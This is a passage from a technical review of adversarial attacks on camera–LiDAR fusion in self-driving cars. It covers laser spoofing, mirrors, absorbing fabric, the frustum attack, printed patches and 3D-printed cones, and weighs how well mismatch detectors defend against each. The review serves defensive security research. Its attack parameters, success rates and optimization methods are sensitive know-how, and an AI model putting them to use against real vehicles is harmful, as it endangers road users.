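Hiding an object takes less precision. In a high-frequency attack, the laser floods the receiver with pulses that mask the real echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the affected point cloud as nearly random noise. The camera image still shows a normal street, so a check of raw geometry should find many inconsistent pixels in that direction. If the LiDAR loses the points entirely, the check has to treat the gap as evidence.

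Spoofers have become much more capable since 2019, when Cao, Zhou and colleagues published *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Their spoofer could alter only an 8° horizontal section of the scan. Five metres ahead of the car, that section is about 70 centimetres wide, much narrower than a car. Injecting a wall or another shape did not fool the object detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, so the researchers used white-box access to search for arrangements of points that the network would mistake for an obstacle. They succeeded about 75% of the time.

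*D-SLAMSpoof*, by Nagata, Koide and colleagues, reports that by 2026 research had shown that attackers could replace nearly all points across 80°. A tracking device with a camera and a motorized turntable can keep the laser pointed at a moving LiDAR. Nagata and colleagues used this ability to inject a false wall that moved towards and away from the LiDAR. This disrupted localization, in which a vehicle works out its own position, here by lining up successive scans.

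In simulation, the moving wall caused position errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. In indoor tests with a real 16-beam LiDAR, the success rate was close to 100% for all three localization programs. Each program processed the recorded data 100 times with different random settings, so the figure does not measure how often a laser would hit a passing car. The wall would also be hard to reconcile with a camera image, because it covers a large part of the view and the camera records no wall there.

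Keeping the laser on target gets harder as a car approaches. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h will pass 5 metres to the side of the laser. To follow the car, the laser has to turn by 1.6° per second when the car is 50 metres up the road, and by 80° per second when it is 5 metres up the road. This favours attacks from far ahead, although the target appears smaller there and the same error in angle moves the beam further off the sensor.

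*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing attack on a robot's localization over a long journey. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues studied spoofing at high speed and long distance in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). They tested a hiding attack on a full vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system, at 5 km/h on a private road at night. They chose that speed to avoid damaging the test site, so it is not the attack's upper speed limit.

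The LiDAR's design may limit attacks more than speed does. Many newer sensors either randomize the time between pulses, which scatters an attacker's false points, or send pulses in a pattern that lets the sensor reject other light. Nagata and colleagues expect their attack to be less effective against such sensors. Flooding is harder to stop, and *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adaptive versions of the high-frequency attack still work against LiDARs with timing fingerprints. It proposes a chip that changes random parameters with every shot so that the sensor can use only echoes of its own laser.

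These defences therefore do more to prevent appearing attacks than hiding attacks. With a new LiDAR, it is more important to test whether a mismatch detector can detect real objects disappearing from the point cloud.

### Interference and malware

Attackers can reach a LiDAR with electromagnetic interference as well as light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this interference, which can enter the circuits that receive the laser light, the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's condition and the parts that steer its beam. It can make LiDARs malfunction even if they have passed strict tests for electromagnetic compatibility.

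Radio waves directed at the LiDAR can also reach a nearby camera. They might disturb its electronics or cables, but their effect on the camera is an open question. Disturbing both sensors is much easier than making them report the same false scene, and random errors in both would probably increase the mismatch.

Laser spoofing and interference usually stop affecting the sensor when the signal stops. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor. The paper studies a way around these requirements, in which a modulated signal activates malware already inside the LiDAR. This malware could give an attacker much of the digital attacker's freedom over the LiDAR stream, but no control over the camera.

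### Fabric that absorbs infrared light

An attacker can remove LiDAR points without any electronics. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered roadside objects with a black fabric that absorbs more than 95% of near-infrared light. The LiDAR received almost no echo and recorded a hole in the point cloud. The aim was again to disrupt localization, so they covered the places the software relied on most to align scans.

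In a road test with a 16-beam LiDAR, hiding one region raised one network's position error between two scans from 0.13 to 5.95 metres. This was close to a worst case, because Lao and colleagues picked a pair of scans they knew to be vulnerable and the vehicle relied on LiDAR alone. They also removed six regions from recorded data in Autoware, which used GPS and motion sensors as well. The position error reached only 0.5 metres, and GPS gradually corrected it after the vehicle left the area.

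In simulations by Lao and colleagues, the fabric still worked when turned up to 30° away from facing the car, though its average effect was small. Five sheets, each 2.1 metres wide, reduced the share of scan pairs that the same network lined up accurately from 94.4% to 91.5% or less at every angle tested.

The fabric is also clearly visible to a camera, as a large black patch that may look out of place beside a road. Lao and colleagues propose, but do not test, a check that would map the camera image onto the point cloud and raise an alarm where the camera detects a suspicious object but the LiDAR records few or no points.

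Such a check has to detect missing LiDAR data. Many comparisons use only pixels where both sensors give a depth, so they would skip the hole. But counting every hole as a mismatch would cause false alarms on clean scans, because a LiDAR gets no echo from the sky and often none from glass or a wet road. The check therefore needs camera evidence that a solid object should be there. This is hard to get at night, when a black sheet looks much like the darkness around it. Lao and colleagues suggest relying more on thermal cameras and radar in poor light.

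### What a mirror shows each sensor

A LiDAR assumes that each pulse travels to an object and back in a straight line. If a pulse hits a mirror, bounces onto another surface and returns the same way, the LiDAR adds the two distances and records a point behind the mirror:

$$d = d_{\text{LiDAR to mirror}} + d_{\text{mirror to surface}}.$$

*Seeing is Deceiving* used this effect against a car with a 128-beam LiDAR. In the hiding attack, a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror stood between the stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres away. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles. The LiDAR recorded what looked like open road instead of a hole, so a search for missing points would probably find nothing.

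In the appearing attack, the mirrors reflected a roadside structure. Autoware reported a nonexistent car with 65% confidence when the mirror area was 0.36 square metres and 74% when it was 0.6 square metres. The test car then drove itself towards the larger mirror at 8 km/h and stopped for the false object at all three mirror angles.

The attacker can control the false object's position with the mirror's angle and its apparent density with the mirror's size, but keeping the object in view is harder. The team fitted a formula to the distances at which the false points appeared. For three typical combinations of angle and size, it predicts that the points appear over a stretch of only 2 to 3 metres. At 8 km/h, a car takes at least a second to cover that distance, and its LiDAR completes ten or more scans. At 50 km/h, it completes about two. This estimate extends the formula well beyond the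 speeds tested, but it suggests that a fixed mirror is mainly a threat to slow cars.

The team describes the false object as visible only to the LiDAR and suggests comparing the LiDAR's detections with a camera's. They tried a thermal camera, which recorded no temperature difference at the false car's location. In the hiding attack, the thermal camera showed the mirror as a panel cooler than the road. They do not report a test with an ordinary camera.

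Basic optics suggests that an ordinary camera facing a silvered mirror would show the same reflected roadside structure as the LiDAR, because the mirror reflects both visible and infrared light. A flat mirror's image also stays in one place wherever the viewer is. Stereo cameras should therefore place the structure behind the mirror, at the distance the LiDAR reports, and a check of raw geometry might find no mismatch. Comparing detected objects could work better, because the outputs would conflict if the LiDAR network detected a car and the camera network detected part of a building in a mirror.

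The hiding attack raises the same doubt. A mirror between the car and the cone can also block the camera's view of the cone and show a reflection of the road in its place. Both sensors would then miss the cone, though this depends largely on where they are mounted. The LiDAR in these tests was 2.2 metres above the ground, and a lower camera might see past the edge of the mirror or see a different reflection. The camera might also detect the mirror's frame or stand.

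Mirrors may give an attacker matching false data in both the camera and LiDAR streams without any optimization, so it would be unsafe to count them as a one-sensor attack until someone records both streams in front of a mirror.

### The channels side by side

Object shape reaches both the camera and the LiDAR, as the 3D-printed object from 2021 showed. Metal foil mainly affects radar. An attacker with two devices can combine channels from different rows of the table.

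| Channel | Camera | LiDAR | Attacker's control | Duration on a moving target | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and stickers | Colours and texture change | Distances stay correct; echo strength may change | Close control of the pattern | While the surface is in view | Yes, including driving video |
| Projected light | Extra light in the image | Little effect from visible light; infrared may interfere | Can brighten but not darken | While the beam stays on and aimed | Yes |
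| Added lens | Objects change size and position | No change | One scale factor for the area covered | Until someone removes it | Yes, on a prototype vehicle |
| Scratched cover | Streaks near bright lights | No change | Four numbers; needs a suitable light | Returns with each suitable light, mostly at 15–30 m | Yes, with fixed cameras and a moving car |
| LiDAR spoofing | Probably none; infrared spot possible | False or missing points across up to 80° | Precise on older sensors, poor on newer ones | While the laser stays on target | Yes; hiding attack on a full vehicle at 5 km/h |
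| Electromagnetic interference | Unknown | Malfunctions and altered output | Depends on the circuit affected | While the signal lasts | Yes, on LiDARs |
| Infrared-absorbing fabric | Black patch | Missing points | Place and size; exact angle matters little | While the fabric is in view | Yes, with a 16-beam LiDAR |
| Mirror | Probably the same reflection; untested | False objects, or road in place of a real one | Angle sets position, area sets density | About 2–3 m of travel for a false object | Yes, at up to 8 km/h |
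| Object shape | Changes | Changes | One shape determines both | While the object is in view | Yes, 3D-printed |

How long an attack must last depends on the software that processes the sensor data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, can carry an error through frames in which the attack fails. So a spoofer that works only some of the time may still produce a steady false car.

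A mismatch detector can catch the attack in any frame, but to avoid reacting to false alarms, it might have to wait for several alarms in a row before it slows the car. An attack that lasts two scans could be over by then, although a cautious tracker might ignore an object that appears so briefly. Tests of short attacks therefore need to run the detector and tracker together, with the waiting rules the car would use on the road.

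## Test an attack confined to one sensor

An attacker who can change only one data stream can't cancel a mismatch, so physical limits should help a mismatch detector more in this test than in any other. How much they help depends on whether the detector uses the same information as the perception system it protects.

### The attack that remains when one stream is fixed

Suppose the camera data consist of just two numbers, and let $\delta$ be the attacker's change to them. The perception task, such as deciding whether a pedestrian is ahead, depends on the data only along a direction $w$, so the change shifts its result by $w\cdot\delta$. The detector uses the data along another direction, $u$, and compares the value with one from the LiDAR. Both directions have length 1, and their correlation is $\rho = w\cdot u$. If the sensors agree exactly on clean data and the LiDAR data are fixed, the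 attacker has to solve

$$\max_\delta\; w\cdot\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad |u\cdot\delta|\le\tau,\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon.$$

Split $\delta$ into an amount $a$ along $u$ and an amount $b$ at right angles to it. The shift in the task's result is then $\rho a + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,b$. Without a detector, the attacker points the whole change along $w$ and gets a shift of $\epsilon$. That choice has $a=\rho\epsilon$, so it sets off the alarm if $\tau<\rho\epsilon$. To avoid the alarm, the attacker moves along $u$ only as far as the threshold allows and uses the rest of the budget at right angles, which gives

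$$\rho\tau + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\epsilon^2-\tau^2}.$$

With $\epsilon=1$ and $\tau=0.2$, the largest shift that raises no alarm is as follows.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Largest shift, LiDAR fixed | Largest shift, LiDAR also editable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the attacker changes the LiDAR's value by the same amount as the camera's, and the detector has no effect, assuming the LiDAR change doesn't undo the damage to the task. If the LiDAR's value stays fixed, the detector reduces the attack's effect but doesn't eliminate it. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the attacker keeps 61% of the original effect, so the attack still works if a shift of 0.5 is enough to hide the pedestrian.

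A stricter threshold only partly limits the attack. Even at $\tau=0$, which would cause constant false alarms on real data, an attacker facing a correlation of 0.9 could still shift the result by 0.44. Raising the correlation to 0.99 at the original threshold reduces the possible shift more. Comparing more features can raise the correlation. If a detector measures the mismatch along two perpendicular directions that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the task, their combined correlation is 0.85, and the largest shift falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

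Ordinary disagreement between the sensors helps the attacker in some frames. If the sensors already differ by 0.1 in the direction opposite to the attack, the attacker can move 0.3 along $u$ before the alarm goes off, and the largest shift at a correlation of 0.9 rises from 0.61 to 0.69.

Real networks are not linear, and their equivalent of $\rho$ varies from scene to scene, but a similar partial reduction appears in practice. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* tests a LiDAR-only defence that divides each detected car into small parts and rejects it if most of them don't look like parts of a real object. White-box attackers optimized a false car to fool both the object detector and this defence. Against the PointPillars detector, the defence cut their success rate from about 45% to between 12.5% and 22%, depending on its settings.

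In the linear example, orthogonal aims are easy to pursue together, because the attacker can damage the task without affecting the detector. The paper suggests that the two aims may be hard to pursue together because they are orthogonal, but the result fits better with aims that conflict, or with an optimizer that didn't find the best attack.

### False points in line with a real car

LiDAR spoofing is naive when the attacker adds false points without regard to what the camera records. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues measured how well sensor fusion resists it in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Naive spoofing often fooled LiDAR-only detectors when the false car was 5 to 8 metres ahead and had at least 60 points. Against three of the four fusion algorithms, its success rates were generally below 5%, because the camera recorded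 nothing that could be paired with the false points. The fourth, EPNet, resisted it less well, but nearly 40% of EPNet's detections were false even on clean KITTI data.

To get around this, the same team designed the frustum attack, which places the false points in line with an object that the camera does detect. The camera's box around that object, extended outwards from the camera, encloses a pyramid of space, a section of which is called a frustum. Every LiDAR point inside the pyramid projects into the box, whatever its distance.

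The camera network detects the real car as usual. The fusion software then looks for LiDAR points that belong to that car and finds both the real points and the false ones. Depending on its design, the software may report a second car, lose the real one, or report a single car at the wrong distance. Some fusion networks allow only one object per camera box, so a false car replaces the real one.

The false points line up with the car when viewed from the LiDAR's position. Because the camera is mounted elsewhere, they appear slightly shifted in its image. If the two sensors are 30 centimetres apart and the focal length is 720 pixels, moving a point from 20 to 30 metres away shifts it by 3.6 pixels. A car 1.5 metres tall is 54 pixels tall at 20 metres, so most of the points would stay inside its box.

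The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but doesn't need access to the camera or the perception software. Random clusters of points worked about as well as points arranged in the outline of a car, so precise placement matters little.

### How often the frustum attack worked

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated the attack on three LiDAR-only detectors and four fusion algorithms. For every car in KITTI's validation set that an algorithm detected without an attack, they tried 2 to 200 false points at distances from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. They simulated more than 75 million attacks.

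At least one combination of number and distance produced a false detection for nearly 100% of the cars 15 to 40 metres away. The same held up to 60 metres for every algorithm except Frustum-ConvNet. Hiding the real car was harder, but at 35 metres at least one combination worked for about half of all cars with every algorithm except EPNet. On average, the smallest successful attack used fewer than 20 points at nearly all distances.

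These figures show how many cars are vulnerable to at least one combination, so a single attempt would succeed less often. For example, if each of 100 combinations had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one would work for 99.4% of cars. An attacker on the road doesn't know in advance which combination will work, but can predict the general pattern. Success rose with distance from the real car, and attacks very close to it mostly failed because the detector merged the two.

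In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points on it. Adding 20 false points about 7 metres behind it made the fusion network Frustum-PointNet report the car at the false position.

Two simulated sequences give a better idea of repeated attempts. Both used Frustum-PointNet with a tracker that rejects detections too far from an object's predicted path. In the first sequence, ten clusters of false points over two seconds imitated a car accelerating towards the attacked vehicle. The network detected eight clusters, and the tracker accepted all eight and then predicted a collision in just over a second. In the second sequence, the attacked vehicle was following another car on a highway. Five clusters, each further away than the last, made the leading car appear to pull ahead, so an adaptive cruise control would have sped up and closed the real gap.

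Hallyburton and colleagues also fed altered recordings to Apollo. When they added false points in front of a real car, Apollo detected a nearby obstacle and braked hard, although its image detector kept detecting the real car. They couldn't alter the sensor data live, so they ran Apollo on the recordings first and then replayed its commands in a driving simulator.

In the physical test, a spoofer behind a parked car injected clusters into a 16-beam LiDAR and moved them closer and further away in a steady sequence. This shows that an attacker can control the distance of points in line with a real object. But the LiDAR and the spoofer stood still, and the target car moved only in some runs. The newer tracking hardware described earlier makes an attack on a moving vehicle more plausible, but the success rates above all come from simulated points.

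### Defences that use only the LiDAR

The frustum attack also evaded three defences against false cars. CARLO rejects a detected object if too many LiDAR points lie behind it, since a solid car would have blocked those pulses. SVF is the segmentation defence from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, and ShadowCatcher checks whether the space behind an object looks like a LiDAR shadow. Hallyburton and colleagues reimplemented all three because the original code wasn't available.

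With CARLO in place, between 92.3% and 100% of the frustum attacks they sampled still succeeded, depending on the detector. With SVF, 90.3% succeeded. ShadowCatcher stopped more of them, with 57.8% to 90.5% still succeeding against the fusion algorithms, but it also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects, so it would be unusable in this form. They attribute its poor performance partly to the original study's use of hand-labelled boxes, which a car on the road doesn't have.

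The SVF result shows that an adaptive test can be misleading. Earlier attackers who optimized false points against SVF could not make them look like part of a vehicle. The frustum attack needed no such optimization and put the points somewhere the earlier attackers had not tried.

All the false points in these defence tests were 5 to 16 metres behind the real car, in its LiDAR shadow, where few genuine pulses pass through them. A false car in front would usually have the real car's points behind it, which is the pattern CARLO looks for. The high pass rates therefore don't apply to a false car in front, the placement that made Apollo brake.

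CARLO also gave attackers a new way to hide real cars. Adding points behind a car can make it look as if pulses have passed through it, and CARLO may then delete the car from the list. With 200 randomly placed points, this worked more than 40% of the time on cars 50 metres away. A mismatch detector could have the same weakness if its alarm made the software discard an object.

None of the three defences uses the camera. Their failure says little about whether a camera–LiDAR mismatch detector would catch the frustum attack.

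### LIFE and the test nobody ran

Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, proposed a defence that does compare the two sensors. Called LIFE, it works with a LiDAR and stereo cameras and combines three checks:

- Object matching compares the objects that the camera and the LiDAR detect, as they appear from the front of the car.
- Corresponding points are distinctive points in the stereo images whose positions LIFE compares with a depth image made from the LiDAR data.
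- The sensor reliability check uses a trained model to predict sensor data and measures how far the recorded data differ from the prediction.

Naive spoofing tends to fail all three checks. For example, a false car on an empty road matches no object detected by the camera, its points conflict with the road surface in the stereo images, and its sudden appearance doesn't fit the prediction. According to *Navigating Threats*, LIFE's tests covered basic spoofing but not the full range of what spoofers can do.

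Hallyburton and colleagues argue that the frustum attack would pass LIFE, but they tested it only against three other defences. The project page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists those three as defences the attack has beaten, but says only that the attack "suggests to be stealthy to LIFE".

They make their argument one check at a time. Object matching projects the LiDAR data onto the image, where the false points land on a real car. The corresponding points are few, so the false points can fall between them. The reliability check also uses a front view, which the attack is designed to preserve. Their best evidence is Liu and Park's own statement that LIFE cannot detect false objects when most of the injected points are behind or very near real objects above the ground.

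This makes a failure likely, but the argument is stronger for some placements than others. The frustum attack preserves an object's direction but changes its distance, which affects how large it looks. A car-sized box 10 metres away is 2.5 times as wide and tall in the image as one 25 metres away. If object matching requires enough overlap between the LiDAR and camera boxes, it could reject a false car in front of the real one. LIFE's stereo cameras also measure distance directly, so even a few corresponding points on the right part of the car could reveal the change.

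### How much distance a check leaves open

Geometry determines which false positions each kind of comparison would allow. If two boxes of equal real size share a centre in the image, their overlap is $(Z/Z')^2$, where $Z$ is the nearer distance and $Z'$ the further one. A check that requires 50% overlap therefore accepts any distance from 0.71 to 1.41 times the real one. With the same focal length and camera spacing as before, the disparity check with a 3-pixel tolerance accepts a different range.

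| Real distance of the car | Passes a 50% overlap check | Passes a 3-pixel disparity check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10.6–21.2 m | 13.4–17.0 m |
| 25 m | 17.7–35.4 m | 21.0–31.0 m |
| 35 m | 24.7–49.5 m | 27.6–47.9 m |
| 50 m | 35.4–70.7 m | 36.1–81.4 m |

When the real car is 15 metres away, the disparity check lets the attacker place false points only about 2 metres in front of or behind it, and the frustum attack tends to fail that close to the car. At 35 metres, false points 12 metres behind the car would pass both checks. In terms of the linear example, the driving task depends most on distance, and a comparison of image directions has almost no correlation with distance. Stereo depth correlates with it strongly at close range and less strongly far away.

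The attack in which 20 points moved a car from 25 to about 32 metres falls just outside the disparity tolerance, but it still might not cause an alarm. Zhang builds two depth maps from three sensors and measures the share of inconsistent pixels across the whole image. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also describes this approach. Twenty false points are about 8% of the LiDAR points in the car's direction but roughly 0.1% of those in the camera's view. Calculating the share separately for each detected object would make the check much more sensitive to these points, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm.

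*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later showed the benefit of comparing distances. It assumes that malicious hardware or software inside one sensor can alter that sensor's data but cannot access the car's perception system. The researchers tested five attacks on the LiDAR, in simulation with Apollo and on recorded data. A monitor for disagreement between the sensors reduced the success rate of attacks that create false objects to under 20%.

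They also changed how the software fused the sensor data. It built one set of object tracks from the LiDAR data and another from a camera network that estimates each object's distance from a single image, then combined the two sets. This reduced safety-critical incidents to under 5% across all the attacks. If a car is 25 metres away in the camera track and 32 metres away in the LiDAR track, the tracks conflict, so the frustum attack loses much of its advantage.

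These results are encouraging for defending against one-sensor attacks, but the attackers had only partial information and didn't optimize their attacks against the new defences. Distance estimates from a single image are also imprecise, which again gives an attacker some room to evade detection.

### Removing points from the LiDAR data

An attacker limited to the LiDAR can also hide an object by removing its points. *You Can't See Me* (2022) tested this attack against three fusion systems, including Frustum-ConvNet and the one in Autoware, using pedestrians and vehicles as targets, and reports that it remained effective against all three. The paper used 200 samples that the detectors had recognized with high confidence before the attack.

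The untouched camera image still shows the pedestrian. Frustum-ConvNet uses the image to choose a region and then needs LiDAR points in that region to place a box, so it can still miss the pedestrian when the camera detection is correct. A mismatch detector has a better chance of catching this attack, because a clear camera detection with no matching LiDAR points is unusual at close range. The frustum attack creates no such mismatch, so it is the harder test for a detector, although both attacks can defeat fusion.

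### Printed patches that fool fusion

Attacks on the camera are cheaper because they can use a printed patch, but they have to overcome correct LiDAR data. *What Would Trojans Do?* found that camera-only attacks had little effect on safety because fusion relied heavily on the LiDAR. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect when white-box attackers designed patches for a particular fusion network.

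Their explanation of how this is possible is simple. A fusion network combines camera features $a_j$ and LiDAR features $b_j$ in weighted sums such as

$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j+\sum_j v_{ij}\,b_j.$$

If a patch changes one camera feature $a_1$ by $\Delta$, each fused feature $c_i$ changes by $w_{i1}\Delta$, even though the LiDAR features are correct. The sum includes no check that the camera and LiDAR features agree. The damage depends on the weights, which differ between networks.

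Cheng and colleagues tested six fusion networks on nuScenes recordings with two kinds of patch. One, 2 by 2.5 metres, lay on the road 7 metres in front of a stationary car and was meant to hide everything nearby. The other, 1 by 1 metre, covered part of the back of the vehicle it was meant to hide. The table gives mean average precision for all objects with the road patch, and the target vehicle's average confidence score with the vehicle patch. Cheng and colleagues counted an object as detected if its score was at least 0.3.

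| Fusion network | Precision, without → with road patch | Target's score, without → with vehicle patch |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |

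The road patch produced the study's best-known figure, a drop in precision from 0.824 to 0.353, on one network. It seriously degraded one other and had almost no effect on the remaining four. The vehicle patch worked on all six, lowering the target's score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average while hardly affecting the detection of other objects.

The two vulnerable networks process images with a transformer, which combines information from across the whole image. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, which combines information more locally, the sensitive areas were mostly on the objects themselves. This suggests a different image network could reduce the threat from road patches, but it would not stop a patch on the target.

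The patches also have a limited range. In a test with a larger road patch, precision fell by at least 59% when the patch was 7 to 9 metres away, but by 9% at 9.5 metres and 0.3% at 10 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the stretch from 9 to 7 metres in about 0.14 seconds, so the road patch mainly threatens stationary or slow cars. Patches on a vehicle worked from further away. In a driving simulator, a 1 by 1 metre patch lowered the target's score by 78% at 15 metres, compared with 4% for a 0.5 by 0.5 metre patch.

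### What was physical in the patch test

Cheng and colleagues collected new data only for the camera in their physical experiment. They printed the road patch, laid it on a closed road and photographed it with a phone on a tripod, with three people standing roughly where pedestrians stood in a nuScenes scene. They replaced 30 of the dataset's front-camera images with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data. The pedestrians' average score in BEVFusion-PKU fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it.

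The substitution is reasonable for testing fusion, because a flat patch barely changes the distances a LiDAR measures, and scores without the patch were almost the same as with the original images. It is less suitable for testing a mismatch detector, because the photographs and LiDAR scans came from different places, and small differences between them could raise the mismatch score with or without the patch. The test also leaves out any effect of the patch on the strength of the LiDAR's echoes.

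Cheng and colleagues did not test a mismatch detector, though they acknowledge that one might raise an alarm when the camera and LiDAR outputs conflict.

Whether the attack would trigger an alarm depends on what is compared. As with other printed patterns, a check of raw geometry could miss it. A comparison of detected objects would find a mismatch if the camera-only detector also missed the target, but unpaired boxes are so common in clean nuScenes data that one more would hardly stand out. If the camera-only detector still found the target, there would be no mismatch, even though fusion had missed it.

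Learned features may be more useful here. If the mismatch detector uses the same camera features as the fusion network, a patch that changes them enough to hide a car may also disturb the comparison with the LiDAR. Yang and colleagues' odd-one-out network succeeded against digital attacks on one input, which supports this idea. But those attacks made small changes across the entire input, while a patch makes large changes in a small area. Testing whether the result applies to patches would require recording a printed patch with a camera and a LiDAR simultaneously, and optimizing the patch to fool fusion while keeping the detector below its alarm threshold.

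## Test with one object that both sensors see

An attacker who reshapes a real object changes the image and the point cloud together, and the changes match because they come from the same surface. This single-object attack may therefore create no mismatch for the attacker to cancel. It also needs no laser, precise timing or access to the car's network.

The best-known example is MSF-ADV, the method Cao and colleagues used to design the 3D-printed object they presented in 2021. This hiding attack uses an object in the car's lane, such as a traffic cone, and aims to make the car drive into it.

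### One mesh for two simulated sensors

MSF-ADV starts with a mesh, a 3D model made of triangles, and moves only the triangles' corners, called vertices. It doesn't change the colours, because strange colours would attract attention and are hard to print accurately. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's action $\theta$ is the list of vertex positions.

At each step of the search, one program casts simulated laser pulses at the mesh to produce LiDAR points, $S_l(\theta,v)$, and another draws the same mesh into a camera image, $S_c(\theta,v)$. The car's calibration converts the mesh from LiDAR coordinates to camera coordinates, so the object appears in the right place in both. The search then solves

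$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\,p_c\big(S_c(\theta,v)\big) + p_l\big(S_l(\theta,v)\big)\Big] + \lambda R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta-\theta_0\|_\infty \le 2\text{ cm}.$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_l$ are the confidence scores that the camera and LiDAR networks give the object, and $\theta_0$ is its original shape. The limit keeps each vertex within 2 centimetres of its starting point along each axis. $\mathbb{E}_v$ again averages over viewpoints.

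The term $R$ keeps the object printable by penalizing vertices that move differently from their neighbours. It also holds the lowest point at its original height so that the object doesn't sink into the road. Without the smoothness penalty, 89% of the mesh's faces cut through other faces, which makes printing harder. With it, 14% did, and the attack still succeeded in every scene.

The LiDAR networks created a further difficulty. They divide the space around the car into cells and work with summaries of each cell, such as the number of points in it and their average height. A point either lies in a cell or doesn't, so a slight movement usually leaves the summaries unchanged and gives the search no hint about which way to go. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth function. For a cell of width $L$ centred at $u_m$, a point at $u$ gets the weight

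$$w(u)=\tfrac12\Big[1-\tanh\big(\mu\,(|u-u_m|-L/2)\big)\Big]$$

along one axis, and its total weight is the product over the three axes. Adding up the weights of all the points gives a smooth version of the cell's point count. The other summaries follow in a similar way.

The number $\mu$ sets how sharp the cell boundary is. Suppose a cell is 1 metre wide and a point lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 metres from its centre along the three axes. Ordinary linear interpolation gives the point a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, although it is well inside the cell. With $\mu=100$, the smooth function gives almost exactly 1. A point 1 centimetre from the boundary gets about 0.88 if it is inside and 0.12 if it is outside, so the search can still use the change in weight to choose where to move it.

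The value of $\mu$ mattered more than any other setting. In 20 scenes, the attack's success rate was 100% at $\mu=100$, 75% at 10 and 60% at 1,000. The attack probably did worse at 10 because a low value makes the summaries inaccurate, and at 1,000 because a very high value brings back the abrupt step.

### Results on recorded scenes

Cao and colleagues tested two LiDAR networks from different versions of Apollo, paired with either Apollo's camera network or YOLOv3, which Autoware used. For each type of object, they chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the networks always detected the object's normal version. They designed a new shape for each scene and inserted it digitally 7 metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 40 km/h.

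The cone and a bench evaded both networks in all 100 scenes. A child's toy car did so in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of networks. The cone still evaded both networks in 93% of scenes when its vertices could move at most 1 centimetre along each axis, and in 76% when the limit was half a centimetre.

Random dents of a similar size worked in 8% of scenes, so damage alone doesn't explain the result. The gradients also mattered. A search without them succeeded in only 9% of scenes, even though it tried 2,000 shapes per scene and MSF-ADV needed only 1,000.

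The average success rate across approach positions was over 95%, compared with about 80% without averaging over viewpoints. The approach distances ranged from 5 to 35 metres, but the cone's position varied by only 10 centimetres to either side of the lane's centre. At 5 metres, that changes the direction to the cone by about 1°, so the result applies to a car driving straight at the cone and may not hold for one coming round a bend.

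In a survey of 105 drivers, about 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, and about the same share accepted the normal one.

The largest movement allowed along each axis is about the same as the ranging accuracy of KITTI's LiDAR, so the digital results do not show whether real sensors can record such small changes.

### Printed objects and simulated crashes

The team's only full-size test used a LiDAR without a camera. Early in the project, they printed a 75-centimetre cube that looked like an odd rock, placed it on a quiet road and drove around it with a 64-beam LiDAR. Apollo's older LiDAR network detected the printed cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99.

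This is strong evidence that an altered shape can evade a LiDAR network outside simulation. But the frames came from a few drives past the same object, so they were not independent trials. The two objects may also have reflected infrared light differently, which could account for part of the gap because Apollo's network uses echo strength as well as position.

Cao and colleagues had lost access to the vehicle by the time they wanted to test both sensors, so they printed a cone at 1:6.67 scale, put it on a paper model of a road, and recorded it with a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. They enlarged the point cloud to full size. At 20 positions, the networks detected a normal cone 19 times and missed the altered one 18 times. If each position counts as an independent trial, the attack's true success rate could be from about 68% to 99%.

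The same cone also evaded a pair that used Apollo's older LiDAR network at 17 of the 20 positions, although the attackers had not designed it for that pair. The normal cone was also harder to detect with this pair, which detected it 16 times.

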